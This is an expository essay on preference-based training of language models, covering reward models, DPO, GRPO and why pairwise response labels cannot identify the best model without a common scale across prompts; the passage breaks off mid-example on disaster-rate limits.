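# Preferences over models and preferences over responses: what determines the best language model, and what feedback can reveal it

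## How language models are trained and compared by human preferences

Preference-based training uses people's judgements of a language model's answers to shape how it behaves. Before this stage, the model has learned to continue text from a very large body of writing, and usually to follow instructions from worked examples. People then read two of its answers to the same question and mark the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these judgements to build a numerical score for answers, then trains the model to give answers that score well. Developers often use the same kind of judgement to decide whether the new model is better than the old one.

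Each mark concerns one question, but the developer has to choose a whole model, which will answer every question users ask, and some questions matter far more than others. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example in which two models answer three prompts, a prompt being the text a user sends. On a medical prompt, model A avoids a dangerous error that model B makes, and this is worth 100 units. On each of the other two prompts, B is better by 0.2 units, in matters like spelling and style. B wins two of the three prompts, but A is better overall by 100 − 0.4 = 99.6 units, so a developer who counted wins would choose the worse model.

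That sum counts each prompt once. If each of the two minor prompts came up more than 250 times for every medical one, B's small gains would add up to more than 100, and B would be the better model. Counting wins over a fair sample of real prompts accounts for how often each kind of prompt arises, but not for how much each win is worth.

Two questions are easy to confuse: what makes one model the best of those a developer could have, and what feedback would reveal which model that is. Both need some notation.

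### Prompts, responses and models

We write x for a prompt, which may be a single question or a whole conversation so far, and y for a response. A language model draws its response at random, one fragment of text at a time, and some responses are much more likely than others. A model is therefore a rule, written π, that gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability, π(y|x). If a model names the right drug nine times in ten and the wrong one otherwise, those two responses have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Many papers call π a policy, a term from reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards).

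### From comparisons to a reward

Developers usually collect human preferences as pairwise labels, each recording which of two responses to the same prompt a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on the responses of many models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's response. Developers collect comparisons like this partly because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

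A win shows only that a response was preferred to the other one in its pair. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that both responses may be wrong, or both right, and that a model can still learn from the label. He also describes annotators who mark their choice on a five- or eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only its direction.

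From the labels the developer fits a reward model, which gives a number r(x, y) for the value of response y to prompt x. In practice this is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of text. Rewards are not visible in the data, so something has to connect them to choices, and the standard connection is the Bradley–Terry model, from a paper of 1952:

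P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability. When two responses have equal rewards, people pick each half the time. With a reward gap of 1, they pick the higher-reward response about 73% of the time, with a gap of 2 about 88%, and with a gap of 3 about 95%. The reward model is fitted by choosing r to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over the dataset. At this stage, reward gaps describe how reliably people choose one response over the other. Treating a gap of 2 as worth twice as much as a gap of 1 requires a further assumption.

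The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 1,000 to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent when they differ by an amount f(x) that may vary with the prompt but not with the response. They show that equivalent reward functions predict the same choices and lead to the same trained model.

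### From a reward to a trained model

The obvious next step is to train the model to produce the highest average reward. Developers hold back from doing quite that, because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people's judgement and is least reliable on text unlike the text it learned from. They add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, written π₀ here, and look for the model π that maximises

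average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The average is over prompts and π's responses to them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over π's responses, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets how strongly training penalises π for moving away from π₀. The whole procedure, from labels through reward model to penalised training, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

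If the network could represent any distribution at all, the problem would have an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. The formula is easier to read for two responses at a time. Say the starting model finds them equally likely and their rewards differ by 2. With β = 1, the trained model gives the better one about 7 times as often as the other; with β = 0.5, about 55 times as often. The sizes of the rewards thus do real work, even though the labels contained only directions. And since the same β applies to every prompt, training moves the model furthest on prompts where the reward gaps are large. Lambert describes research on how to spend a "KL budget", and the relative sizes of the rewards decide where it goes.

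Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model. They rearranged the objective's exact solution to express the reward in terms of the trained model, as β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between the two rewards, so the developer can fit the language model directly to the pairwise labels.

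Actual recipes have become much more complicated. Lambert reports that the recipe developers treated as standard around the release of ChatGPT had three steps. In OpenAI's InstructGPT, the usual reference for this recipe, the steps were instruction training on the order of 10,000 examples, training a reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. By 2026, the leading models go through many rounds of training, and several openly documented recipes train separate specialists in different domains before merging their skills into one model. Much of the added training uses rewards that a program can verify, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Preference training remains one part of the process, largely for qualities that no program can check. Verifiable rewards also leave the weighting problem unsolved, since a correct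 answer to a puzzle and a correct answer about a drug dose both earn one point unless someone decides otherwise.

Comparisons of finished models have the same form as the preference data used in training. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website, a visitor sees two models' responses to the same prompt and votes for one or declares a tie. Pairwise choices between responses are therefore often used both to train a model and to evaluate it.

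### Preferences over responses and preferences over models

Ordinal feedback records only which of two responses is better. Cardinal feedback also records how much better it is. One form of cardinal feedback, which Whitfill and Slocum collect, is the most a person would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Their standard for cardinal feedback is that an improvement of 5 must be worth exactly as much as five improvements of 1. An ordinary rating scale does not meet this standard, because nobody has established that a five-star response is five times as good as a one-star response.

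Preferences also differ in what a person is comparing. A response-level preference is between two responses to the same prompt, while a model-level preference is between two whole models, judged on all their responses to all prompts together. Whitfill and Slocum give the example of choosing between GPT-4o and Grok 3, which they say might take a person weeks.

Preferences over responses can be derived from preferences over models. Whitfill and Slocum define a response-level preference by considering a change to a model's answer to a single prompt from y to y′. If the developer prefers the changed model regardless of what the rest of the model looks like, then the developer prefers y′ to y as a response to that prompt. Deriving preferences over models from preferences over responses is harder. A developer may know the better response on each of the three prompts in their example and still not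 know which of the two models is better.

A third model, with A's medical answer and B's spelling and style, would be better than either A or B, but training may not be able to reach it. Developers choose from a feasible set, the models that training can reach, which is limited by the capacity of the network and the penalty for leaving the starting model. (For the mathematics, Whitfill and Slocum treat the penalty as a rule that the model must stay within a fixed distance of where it began, which is equivalent for a suitable choice of distance.) Within this set, doing better on one prompt can mean doing worse on another. If training could reach every conceivable model, and the value of a model were the sum of the values of its responses, ordinal labels would be enough, because developers could find the best response to each prompt and build the model that gives all of them.

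There is some evidence that this happens in ordinary training. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but on 27% of the comparisons it was higher than before training, which means that the rejected response had become more likely relative to the preferred one. This is a single run with a small sample, and a shift in the relative probability of two stored responses does not necessarily mean that users get worse answers. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that training improves the responses to every prompt.

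### What data can and cannot identify

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely under stated assumptions. Suppose someone buys a coffee and a bun every morning, and each receipt shows only the total of £5. These receipts are enough to identify the combined price but not the price of the coffee. A single receipt for a coffee alone would be enough to work out both prices. When a quantity is not identifiable, more data of the same kind will not help, and we need a different kind of data or a further assumption.

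Some failures to identify the reward function do not affect which model is best. For example, pairwise labels cannot determine f(x), the amount a reward function adds to every response to a prompt x. Every model has to respond to every prompt, so f(x) changes the value of all models by the same amount.

In the three-prompt example, ordinal labels cannot show which model is better. Suppose the medical difference were worth 0.3 units instead of 100, perhaps because the error was a misspelt brand name. A would then gain 0.3 and lose 0.4, so B would be the better model. But A would still win the medical prompt and B the other two, so the ordinal labels would not change. Collecting more of them would not distinguish the two cases. Whitfill and Slocum build on this to prove that no training method limited to ordinal labels can pick the best feasible model in every case. The labels lack a common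 scale, a unit of value that means the same on every prompt and allows gains on different prompts to be added.

### One evaluator or many

The discussion so far assumes a single person for whom the medical error is worth 100 units, but the labels in a real dataset come from many people, who may want different things. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys this problem using social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Suppose that 70% of the labels on a pair favour the first response. If one person gave all the labels, the figure measures how much that person wavers, but if many people did, it may mean that seven in ten are sure the first response is better and the other three are equally sure of the second. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the same reward gap in both cases. Halpern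 and colleagues argue that fitting one reward to many people's labels already combines their preferences, even if the developer doesn't think of it that way.

Whitfill and Slocum set this difficulty aside by targeting the preference of the developer, a single party with one ranking of models. This is a reasonable description of how a company decides what to release, and it separates the problem of trade-offs between prompts from the problem of disagreement between people. In their experiments, however, the amounts of money come from five hired labellers, not from the developer. To make the amounts comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by a measure of their spread. For a single labeller, this only changes the unit, so it doesn't affect which model comes out best. But when several labellers' amounts are combined in one dataset, it also determines how much weight each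 person gets.

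## What rankings of responses leave out when one person chooses a model

Labels on responses may not be enough to choose a model even when labellers don't disagree. A single developer with perfectly clear preferences could compare every pair of responses to every prompt, never make a mistake, and still not reveal which of two models she prefers. We can find what the labels leave out by starting from her preference over whole models and working down to single responses.

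### When a model's value is a sum over its responses

Adding up gains on different prompts, as in the three-prompt example, needs some justification. Whitfill and Slocum derive the sum from four conditions on the developer's preference over models. Completeness means that, given any two models, she either prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C.

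Continuity and independence involve mixtures of models. A 30/70 mixture of A and C answers each prompt as A would with probability 0.3 and as C would with probability 0.7. Continuity means that if she ranks A above B and B above C, some mixture of A and C is as good to her as B. A developer who would refuse any chance of a fatal error, however small, in exchange for better style violates continuity. Independence means that if she prefers A to B, she still prefers A when both are mixed with the same third model in the same proportions. Independence is the most contestable of the four, since it can fail when the value of one answer depends on the model's other answers.

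The four conditions hold exactly when there is a reward function r such that the developer ranks every model π by

U(π) = Σₓ Σᵧ π(y|x) · r(x, y).

In other words, a model's score is the sum, over all prompts and responses, of the probability of each response to each prompt times its reward. A person meets the four conditions if and only if she ranks models as if by such a sum, whether or not she has ever thought about numbers.

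The theorem comes from decision theory, where Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann studied bets on horse races in 1963. In their set-up, as described in the economics lecture notes *von Neumann & Morgenstern Expected Utility* (2018), horses run a race, and then someone spins a roulette wheel whose prizes depend on which horse won. A bet therefore assigns each horse (or "state", in economists' more general term) a lottery over prizes, just as a language model assigns each prompt a lottery over responses.

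We can represent a model as a table with a row for each prompt, a column for each response and a probability in each cell. Mixing two models averages their tables cell by cell. If preferences over models satisfy independence and continuity, we can assign values to models so that the value of a mixture is the same average of the values of its parts. Any function with this property is a weighted sum of the cell probabilities, and the weights are the rewards r(x, y).

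Many textbook versions also assume that a prize is worth the same whichever horse wins. This assumption fails for a person who wants an umbrella on a rainy day and a hat on a sunny one, an example from the lecture notes. Whitfill and Slocum drop it for the same reason, since "yes" can be the right response to one prompt and a disastrous response to another. But without the assumption, according to the lecture notes, we can no longer tell from a person's preferences how likely she thinks a state is, as distinct from how much she cares about what happens in it.

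For language models, r(x, y) therefore has to include how often the prompt comes up. If prompt x makes up a share p(x) of all use, and the response is worth v(x, y) each time, then r(x, y) = p(x) · v(x, y). Doubling p(x) and halving v(x, y) leaves r(x, y) unchanged, so the developer's ranking of models determines the product but not p(x) and v(x, y) separately.

How much freedom is left in r? Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions r₁ and r₂ rank all models in the same way exactly when

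r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x),

where a is a single positive number for all prompts and b(x) may differ from prompt to prompt. The term b(x) is the harmless amount per prompt that pairwise labels can't determine. The factor a is a change of unit, like switching from pounds to pence.

If two weighted sums put all models in the same order, one must be an increasing function of the other. Both sums preserve averages, so that function must be a straight line, with slope a. The line relates the values of whole models, so a must be the same for every prompt. A developer can therefore change the unit by the same factor on every prompt without changing her preference over models, but changing it on the medical prompt alone changes that preference.

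### From whole models back to single responses

The same formula shows why it makes sense to ask a labeller to compare two responses in isolation. If a model's answer to one prompt x changes from y to y′, the other terms in the sum stay the same, so the model's value changes by r(x, y′) − r(x, y), whatever it does on other prompts. Without independence, whether y′ is better than y might depend on the model's other answers, and then the labeller would have no response-level preference to report.

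A pairwise label gives the sign of r(x, y′) − r(x, y), which is part of what determines the preference over models. Adding up gains and losses across prompts also requires the size of each difference.

### Why no method can recover the best model from pairwise labels

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always pick the best feasible model from pairwise labels. The proof of this impossibility theorem is short and uses two developers who would give identical labels but want different models.

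Suppose the developer in the three-prompt example supplies clinics, and a second developer sells a tool for writing comedy sketches, where a wrong dose does little harm. The second developer's reward for every medical response is a thousandth of the clinic developer's, so the correct medical answer is worth only 0.1 units more to her than the error, rather than 100. Their rewards on the other prompts are identical. The clinic developer still prefers A, but the comedy developer prefers B, because A gains her 0.1 units on the medical prompt and loses her 0.4 on spelling and style.

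Suppose that some method always finds the best feasible model, and that A and B are the only feasible models. The two developers will make the same choice between any two responses to the same prompt, since dividing all the medical rewards by a thousand doesn't change their order. Their datasets are therefore identical, however many labels they contain, and the method returns the same model for both developers. That model is wrong for one of them, because the comedy developer needs B and the clinic developer needs A. Choosing at random would still give at least one of them the wrong model at least half the time.

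The theorem applies to any algorithm for processing the labels. Whitfill and Slocum point out that this includes methods that adjust for strength of preference but estimate that strength with a reward model fitted to ordinal labels. The theorem doesn't show that such methods usually choose badly. A developer who knows that medical errors are serious can, often rightly, give medical prompts more weight, but she is then adding information that the labels don't contain.

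### Three grades of information

The clinic and comedy developers agree about gambles between responses as well as the order of responses. Suppose a third medical response tells the user to ask a pharmacist. The clinic developer puts it 60 units above B's error and 40 below A's correct answer, and the comedy developer puts it 0.06 above the error and 0.04 below the correct answer. If each must choose between the pharmacist response for certain and a gamble that gives the correct answer with probability p and the error otherwise, both will prefer the gamble when p is above 0.6.

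Choices between gambles like this reveal the relative sizes of the gaps between responses to the same prompt, which a ranking does not. The pharmacist response would rank second whether it was nearly as good as the correct answer or nearly as bad as the error. But these choices still don't distinguish the two developers, because both would make the same ones on every prompt.

| What the developer's choices cover | Changes to r that would leave all these choices the same |
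|---|---|
| Single responses to the same prompt | Any change that keeps the order of responses, separately for each prompt |
| Lotteries over responses to the same prompt | a(x) · r(x, y) + b(x), with a separate positive a(x) for each prompt |
| Whole models | a · r(x, y) + b(x), with one positive a for all prompts |

The two preferences that Whitfill and Slocum construct in their impossibility proof agree on how to rank all probability distributions over responses to each prompt, not just single responses. So a dataset could measure strength of preference perfectly within every prompt and still not identify the best model, because it would not show how those strengths compare across prompts.

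Choices between whole models would supply that, even though each choice is ordinal. Consider a model that gives the correct medical answer with probability p, makes the dangerous error otherwise, and has A's weaker spelling and style. The clinic developer gains 100p and loses 0.4 by choosing it over B, so she is indifferent at p = 0.004. An interviewer could find this point by asking only which of the two models she prefers, raising or lowering p after each answer. Ten answers, each halving the range for p, would locate it to within about 0.001. At the point of indifference, the medical improvement is worth 1/0.004 = 250 times the other two combined. The comedy developer would reject the model even at p = 1, so the first questions would distinguish the two developers.

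She also only needs to compare bundles of improvements, not complete models. For example, she can ask whether she would rather fix the medical error or both of the minor faults. A rough answer is often enough. To choose between A and B, she only has to know that the medical improvement is worth more than 0.4, not that it is worth 100.

"Ordinal against cardinal" is therefore an imprecise name for the divide. Ordinal information can be enough if it spans prompts, and even cardinal information isn't enough when it is confined to single prompts. Whitfill and Slocum define cardinal feedback as having a common scale, on which an improvement of 5 is worth five improvements of 1 wherever they occur. Their theorem is correct under that definition, but a reader who takes "cardinal" to mean any measure of intensity will misinterpret it.

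*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives related results for systems that act over many steps. Error-free rankings of courses of action can fail to determine the sizes of rewards, while choices between lotteries determine the value of each course of action up to a unit and a zero point. These lotteries can mix courses of action that begin from different starting points, which is equivalent to comparing across prompts, whereas people labeling language model responses normally compare responses to the same prompt. The paper also shows that choices with random errors can reveal the sizes of rewards, but this depends heavily on the errors having a particular form.

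Not every comparison across prompts helps someone choose a model. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* for labels that compare responses to different prompts, which they expect to train reward models more effectively. These labels record which response is better, but choosing a model requires comparing how much improvements on different prompts matter. Someone can think a flawless limerick is a better response than a passable answer about a drug dose, and still care far more about improving the answer about the dose.

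### When rankings of responses are enough

Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, because its purpose is to identify good responses when the system is in use. This is correct for some uses. Suppose a system drafts sixteen responses to each prompt and a reward model picks the one to send. The choice for one prompt doesn't affect which responses are available for any other, so any scores that put the responses in the right order lead to the same result.

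The same holds for training whenever the developer can train a model to give the best available response to every prompt. If she can optimize each prompt separately but can only reach certain probability distributions over responses, she may need more than a ranking of the responses. For example, one distribution might always give a middling response, while another might give the best and the worst equally often. To choose between them, she needs her preferences over lotteries, but only lotteries over responses to that prompt.

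Rankings also suffice when one feasible model is at least as good as every other on every prompt. For example, an update that corrects one error and leaves all other behaviour unchanged is an improvement however much the error mattered.

Skalse and colleagues give a general test for cases like these. Data are enough for a decision if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also lead to the same decision. Whether an ambiguity is harmless therefore depends on the decision. Even b(x), which never affects the choice of a model, can affect other decisions.

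Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, studied one such decision, where a developer uses reward scores to keep the best 30% of responses from a pool that covers many prompts. Adding a constant to every score on one prompt can move all its responses into or out of the selection. They trained reward models on groups of four rated responses per prompt, and for some models they added a term that matched each prompt's average score to its average rating. Among the larger models, those trained without the term ranked responses within a prompt slightly better (76.1% of pairs against 75.3%) but selected responses rated 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4. The differences are modest, but they show that models that rank responses better within prompts can select worse responses across prompts.

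### What a wrong scale does in training

The penalty for leaving the starting model makes the scale matter even for a network that could represent any distribution at all. Suppose the reward model has the right lottery preferences on each prompt but the wrong scale, so that training uses a(x) · r(x, y) instead of r(x, y). The exact solution from the previous section becomes

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(a(x) · r(x, y)/β) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/(β/a(x))).

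Using the wrong scale a(x) has the same effect as changing the penalty to β/a(x) on each prompt. Training then holds the model too close to its starting point on prompts where a(x) is too small, and lets it move too far where a(x) is too large.

Suppose the clinic developer's reward model has the comedy developer's scale, so that a(x) is 1/1000 on the medical prompt and 1 elsewhere. Let β = 1, and let the starting model be equally likely to give A's response or B's on each prompt. With the right scale, the trained model would almost always give the correct medical answer. With the comedy developer's scale, it gives the better spelling about 55% of the time and the correct medical answer only about 52% of the time. It therefore makes the dangerous error almost half the time, even though the reward model ranks every response correctly.

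This also wastes the limited divergence that the penalty allows. At the solution, slightly more divergence on prompt x would add true value at a rate of β/a(x) per unit of divergence. In the example, the rate is 1,000 on the medical prompt and 1 on the spelling prompt, so the developer could gain a lot by shifting a little divergence from the spelling prompt to the medical prompt. With a common scale, the rate is β on every prompt, so no such gain is available.

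A reward model fitted only to comparisons between responses to the same prompt does not necessarily have the right scale. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) gives the example of a reward gap of 1,000 between two responses to one request and a gap of 1 between two responses to another, and advises against treating such gaps as strengths of preference in DPO training.

Even a good scale can disappear later in training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method, samples several responses to a prompt and makes the model more likely to give those that score above the group's average. Subtracting the average removes b(x), which is harmless. The standard version then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which also removes a(x). *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two responses per prompt,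 only the sign of the difference between their scores is left. For example, scores of 100 and 0 are each 50 from their average, and scores of 0.2 and 0 are each 0.1 from theirs, but after the division both pairs become +1 and −1.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved win rates on two chat benchmarks and made responses more diverse when training used a Bradley–Terry-style reward model. With sparse, error-free rewards, removing it made little difference. The improvement is only indirect evidence that a common scale matters. The paper's explanation is that dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies noise when the scores are close together, which would be a problem even if every prompt were equally important.

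*GOPO* (2026) instead trains on the ranks of responses within each prompt, on the grounds that the sizes of learned rewards are unreliable. That is reasonable, and ranks may well work better than badly scaled scores. But using ranks still involves a choice of weights, because it treats the step from second place to first as equally large on every prompt. That is right only if the prompts are about equally important.

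### Trade-offs in real networks

Real networks can't represent every distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO then finds the closest fit to the true rewards that the network can express, weighting each pair of responses by how often it appears in the data. If the network can't fit all the pairs, DPO favors frequent pairs over rare ones, whether or not the frequent pairs matter more.

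They illustrate this with a single prompt and three responses, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The model starts with equal probabilities and has one adjustable number, θ, which makes them proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Raising θ makes the response worth 2 more likely and the response worth 3 less likely. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the responses worth 2 and 1. DPO has to raise θ to fit them, and at θ = 0.5 the average reward is about 1.88, compared with 2 before training. The model would get worse even if every label were honest and the dataset were infinitely large. The example is deliberately tiny, but it shows that the composition of the dataset determines the trade-offs when nothing else does.

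In the DPO run, 27 of 100 held-out comparisons ended with a higher loss. Whitfill and Slocum conclude from this that ordinary preference training makes arbitrary trade-offs between prompts.

In Gopalan and colleagues' account of DPO, every response's reward is zero at the start of training because no probability has changed yet, so every comparison starts with the same loss, log 2, or about 0.69. A comparison's loss ends above that level only if the trained model's rewards rank the pair in the wrong order. The 27% is therefore the model's error rate on new pairs. With 100 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 36%.

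The model may have got a held-out pair wrong because it generalised badly from its training data or because the label was wrong, rather than because of a trade-off. To show that a trade-off caused the errors, Whitfill and Slocum could have added the 27 pairs to the training data and checked whether the model did worse on the other 73. A falling loss also doesn't prove that the answers have improved. Gopalan and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO lowered the probability of preferred responses, but lowered that of rejected responses even more.

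The theory gives good reason to expect that networks with limited capacity face some trade-offs. But the 27% doesn't measure how large those trade-offs are, or how much value a developer loses because her labels lack a common scale.

### How willingness to pay supplies the scale

Money can serve as a common scale because a labeller could spend the same dollar on a better response to any prompt. If she says she would pay w for the better response, then at any higher price she would rather keep the money and accept the worse one. Each w therefore summarises a series of ordinal choices between a response and a sum of money. The scale doesn't have to be money, and Whitfill and Slocum also tried giving one reference improvement a value of 1 and asking labellers to value all the others relative to it.

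They then fit the reward function by choosing r to minimise

Σ (r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²,

where w is the willingness to pay to move from y to y′. Their positive theorem is that maximising this reward over the feasible set always gives the developer's most preferred model. The proof is brief. If w equals the true difference in value, the fitted rewards match the true ones except for some b(x) on each prompt. By the uniqueness theorem, they rank all models correctly, and so they pick out the best model in any feasible set.

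The theorem assumes that the developer's preference meets the four conditions, since otherwise there is no reward function to recover. It also assumes that value is linear in money, so that an extra dollar is worth the same to her however much she has already spent. A developer might pay $1 for each of a thousand small corrections when asked about them one at a time, but refuse to pay $1,000 for all of them. Her separate answers would add up to more than the corrections are worth to her together, perhaps by enough to outweigh one serious error that she priced correctly.

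The data must also cover every prompt and every pair of responses. The argument needs less than this, because nine comparisons that link ten responses to a prompt are enough to determine their values. But nobody can collect even nine comparisons for every prompt that users might write, so in practice the reward model has to generalise from the prompts in the data to the others, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

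The proof also treats each stated amount as exact. This too is stricter than necessary, because random errors that average to zero would cancel out with enough labels. Systematic errors are more serious. A labeller who is unwilling to name very large sums might price the medical error at $5 when it is worth $100, while pricing the spelling accurately. Then a(x) would be wrong for the medical prompt, and more labels from her would not correct it.

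Finally, the amounts have to reflect how often each prompt occurs. A labeller who sees one conversation will probably state what the better response is worth that once. If each of the two minor prompts comes up more than 250 times for every medical one, B is the better model, but adding up the labeller's answers once per prompt would still favour A, even if every answer were accurate. The developer can correct for this by multiplying each amount by the prompt's frequency, or by training on prompts in the proportions in which users send them. Whitfill and Slocum's prompts come from Chatbot Arena and a dataset released by Anthropic, so a developer whose users ask for different things would have to reweight them.

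## Preferences over models that no score for single responses can express

Whitfill and Slocum's guarantee for willingness-to-pay labels holds only if the developer's preference satisfies independence, meaning that mixing each of two models with a third in the same proportion never changes which of the two she prefers. A developer with some ordinary wishes that violate independence could price every response exactly and still not find the best model, because no set of scores for single responses ranks the models as she does.

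### Wanting half of each

Suppose a user asks a model which of two friends should go first in a game. Response A names one friend and response B names the other. The user doesn't care who goes first, so a model that always gives A is as good to her as one that always gives B. But she would prefer a model that gives each answer half the time.

A model that gives A with probability p has the value p · r(A) + (1 − p) · r(B). Always giving A and always giving B are equally good only if r(A) = r(B), and then every p has the same value. If the rewards differ, the value is highest when p is 0 or 1, so no pair of rewards makes p = 1/2 uniquely best.

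The user's preferences conflict with independence. She prefers the half-and-half model to the one that always gives A. Mixing each of them equally with the model that always gives B turns the half-and-half model into one that gives A a quarter of the time, and the always-A model into the half-and-half model. By independence, she should then prefer the model that gives A a quarter of the time to the half-and-half model, but she prefers the half-and-half model.

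If a labeller asked this user how much she would pay to get A instead of B, she would answer "nothing", which would be correct and exact but would leave out everything she wants from the model.

The penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't help. When two responses have equal rewards, penalised training keeps the ratio between their probabilities. If the starting model names the first friend 80% of the time, so will the trained one. The developer could cancel this bias by scoring B above A by β · log 4, which is about 1.39 when β = 1. But no labeller could report that number, because it depends on β and the starting model's probabilities. The developer would have to calculate it, and recalculate it whenever either changed. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) points out that without a penalty, maximising average reward puts all the probability on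 the highest-scoring response. The paper contrasts this with a model that gives responses in proportion to people's preferences. Matching those preferences is a different reason for wanting a mixture.

### Wanting two people treated alike

Two tenants in the same position ask a housing office's assistant whether they may keep a cat. The office accepts either answer, A (yes) or B (no), as long as both tenants get the same one. (A, B) denotes the model that gives A to tenant 1 and B to tenant 2. The office prefers both (A, A) and (B, B) to either (A, B) or (B, A).

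If a sum of response scores represents this preference, then preferring (A, A) to (A, B) requires

r(1, A) + r(2, A) > r(1, A) + r(2, B), so r(2, A) > r(2, B).

Preferring (B, B) to (B, A) requires

r(1, B) + r(2, B) > r(1, B) + r(2, A), so r(2, B) > r(2, A).

These can't both be true. The office can't put a fixed price on tenant 2's answer, because its value depends on what tenant 1 was told. If matching answers are worth $10, a yes for tenant 2 is worth $10 more than a no when tenant 1 got a yes, and $10 less when tenant 1 got a no. A labeller who saw only the second conversation, and thought both cases equally likely, would average the two and record a difference of zero.

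Independence fails here because Whitfill and Slocum mix models separately for each prompt. An equal mixture of (A, A) and (B, B) gives each tenant a yes half the time, and so does an equal mixture of (A, B) and (B, A). The two mixtures are therefore the same model, even though the office prefers both models in the first mixture to both in the second. A single coin toss for both tenants would give them the same answer, but a table with separate probabilities for each prompt cannot represent that link.

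Reinforcement-learning researchers know the reverse of this example. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) asks which tasks a designer can express with a Markov reward, which depends on the agent's current situation and action but not on what it did earlier. In one of the paper's cases, an agent has two situations and two possible actions in each, and the designer accepts only the two policies that choose different actions in the two situations. Any Markov reward that makes both policies optimal also makes the other two optimal. A task closer to the tenants' is to always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. No Markov reward ranks the four policies that do this above all the others.

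Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 sets at a time, in small environments that mostly had four situations and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, a Markov reward could express only some of the sets, and the share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Developers don't choose their goals at random, so these shares don't measure how often a real goal is inexpressible, but they do show that the counterexamples aren't confined to a few contrived cases.

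### Diversity, consistency, fairness and rare disasters

Scores for single responses can express many preferences that seem to be about the whole model. If a user asks for five ways to improve a city's transport, a varied list can score higher than a repetitive one, because the list is a single response. A preference for diversity violates independence when it is about separate answers to the same prompt, as in the example of the two friends.

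When a question has a right answer, scoring single responses usually produces consistency too. Two patients will hear the same correct dose if that dose scores highest for each of them. Such scores can't fully capture the value of matching answers for their own sake, but they can still put a favoured model on top. If the housing office scores yes above no for both tenants, one of its two favourite models, (A, A), ranks first. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that a reward can make any single policy optimal if that policy always acts the same way in the same situation. They also ask that the reward put all policies in the right order, because training often ends short of the optimum. The office's scores fail that test because they rank (A, B) above (B, B). If training can't reach (A, A), the office may end up with a model that gives the two tenants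 different answers.

A score for single responses can express a preference for fairness between groups if fairness means giving some people's prompts more weight, since the developer can multiply the rewards on those prompts. It generally can't if she judges a model by how well it serves the group it serves worst. Suppose one model gives 10 units of value to one group and nothing to another, and a second model does the reverse. By her standard both are worth 0, but an equal mixture of the two gives each group 5 and is better than either. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can replace several only when the goal is equivalent to a weighted sum of them. A worst-group goal meets this condition only if the same group is worst off under every policy.

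A large negative score can express the simplest form of aversion to rare disasters. If a disastrous answer scores 1,000,000 points below an ordinary one and occurs once in 10,000 uses, it lowers the average score by 100 points. A score can also express a preference for a reliably decent answer over an even chance of a superb or a useless one. If the decent answer scores 5 and the useless one 0, the superb one must score less than 10.

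A limit on the rate of disasters breaks independence. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* with a small example of maximising one reward subject to a limit on another. The same reversal is easy to construct for language models. Suppose a developer wants the highest-quality model that gives dangerous answers at most 1% of the time. A third model, R, never gives dangerous answers and has a quality of 40.

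| Model | Dangerous answers | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1% | 50 |
| Q | 2% | 80 |
| P mixed equally with R | 0.5% | 45 |
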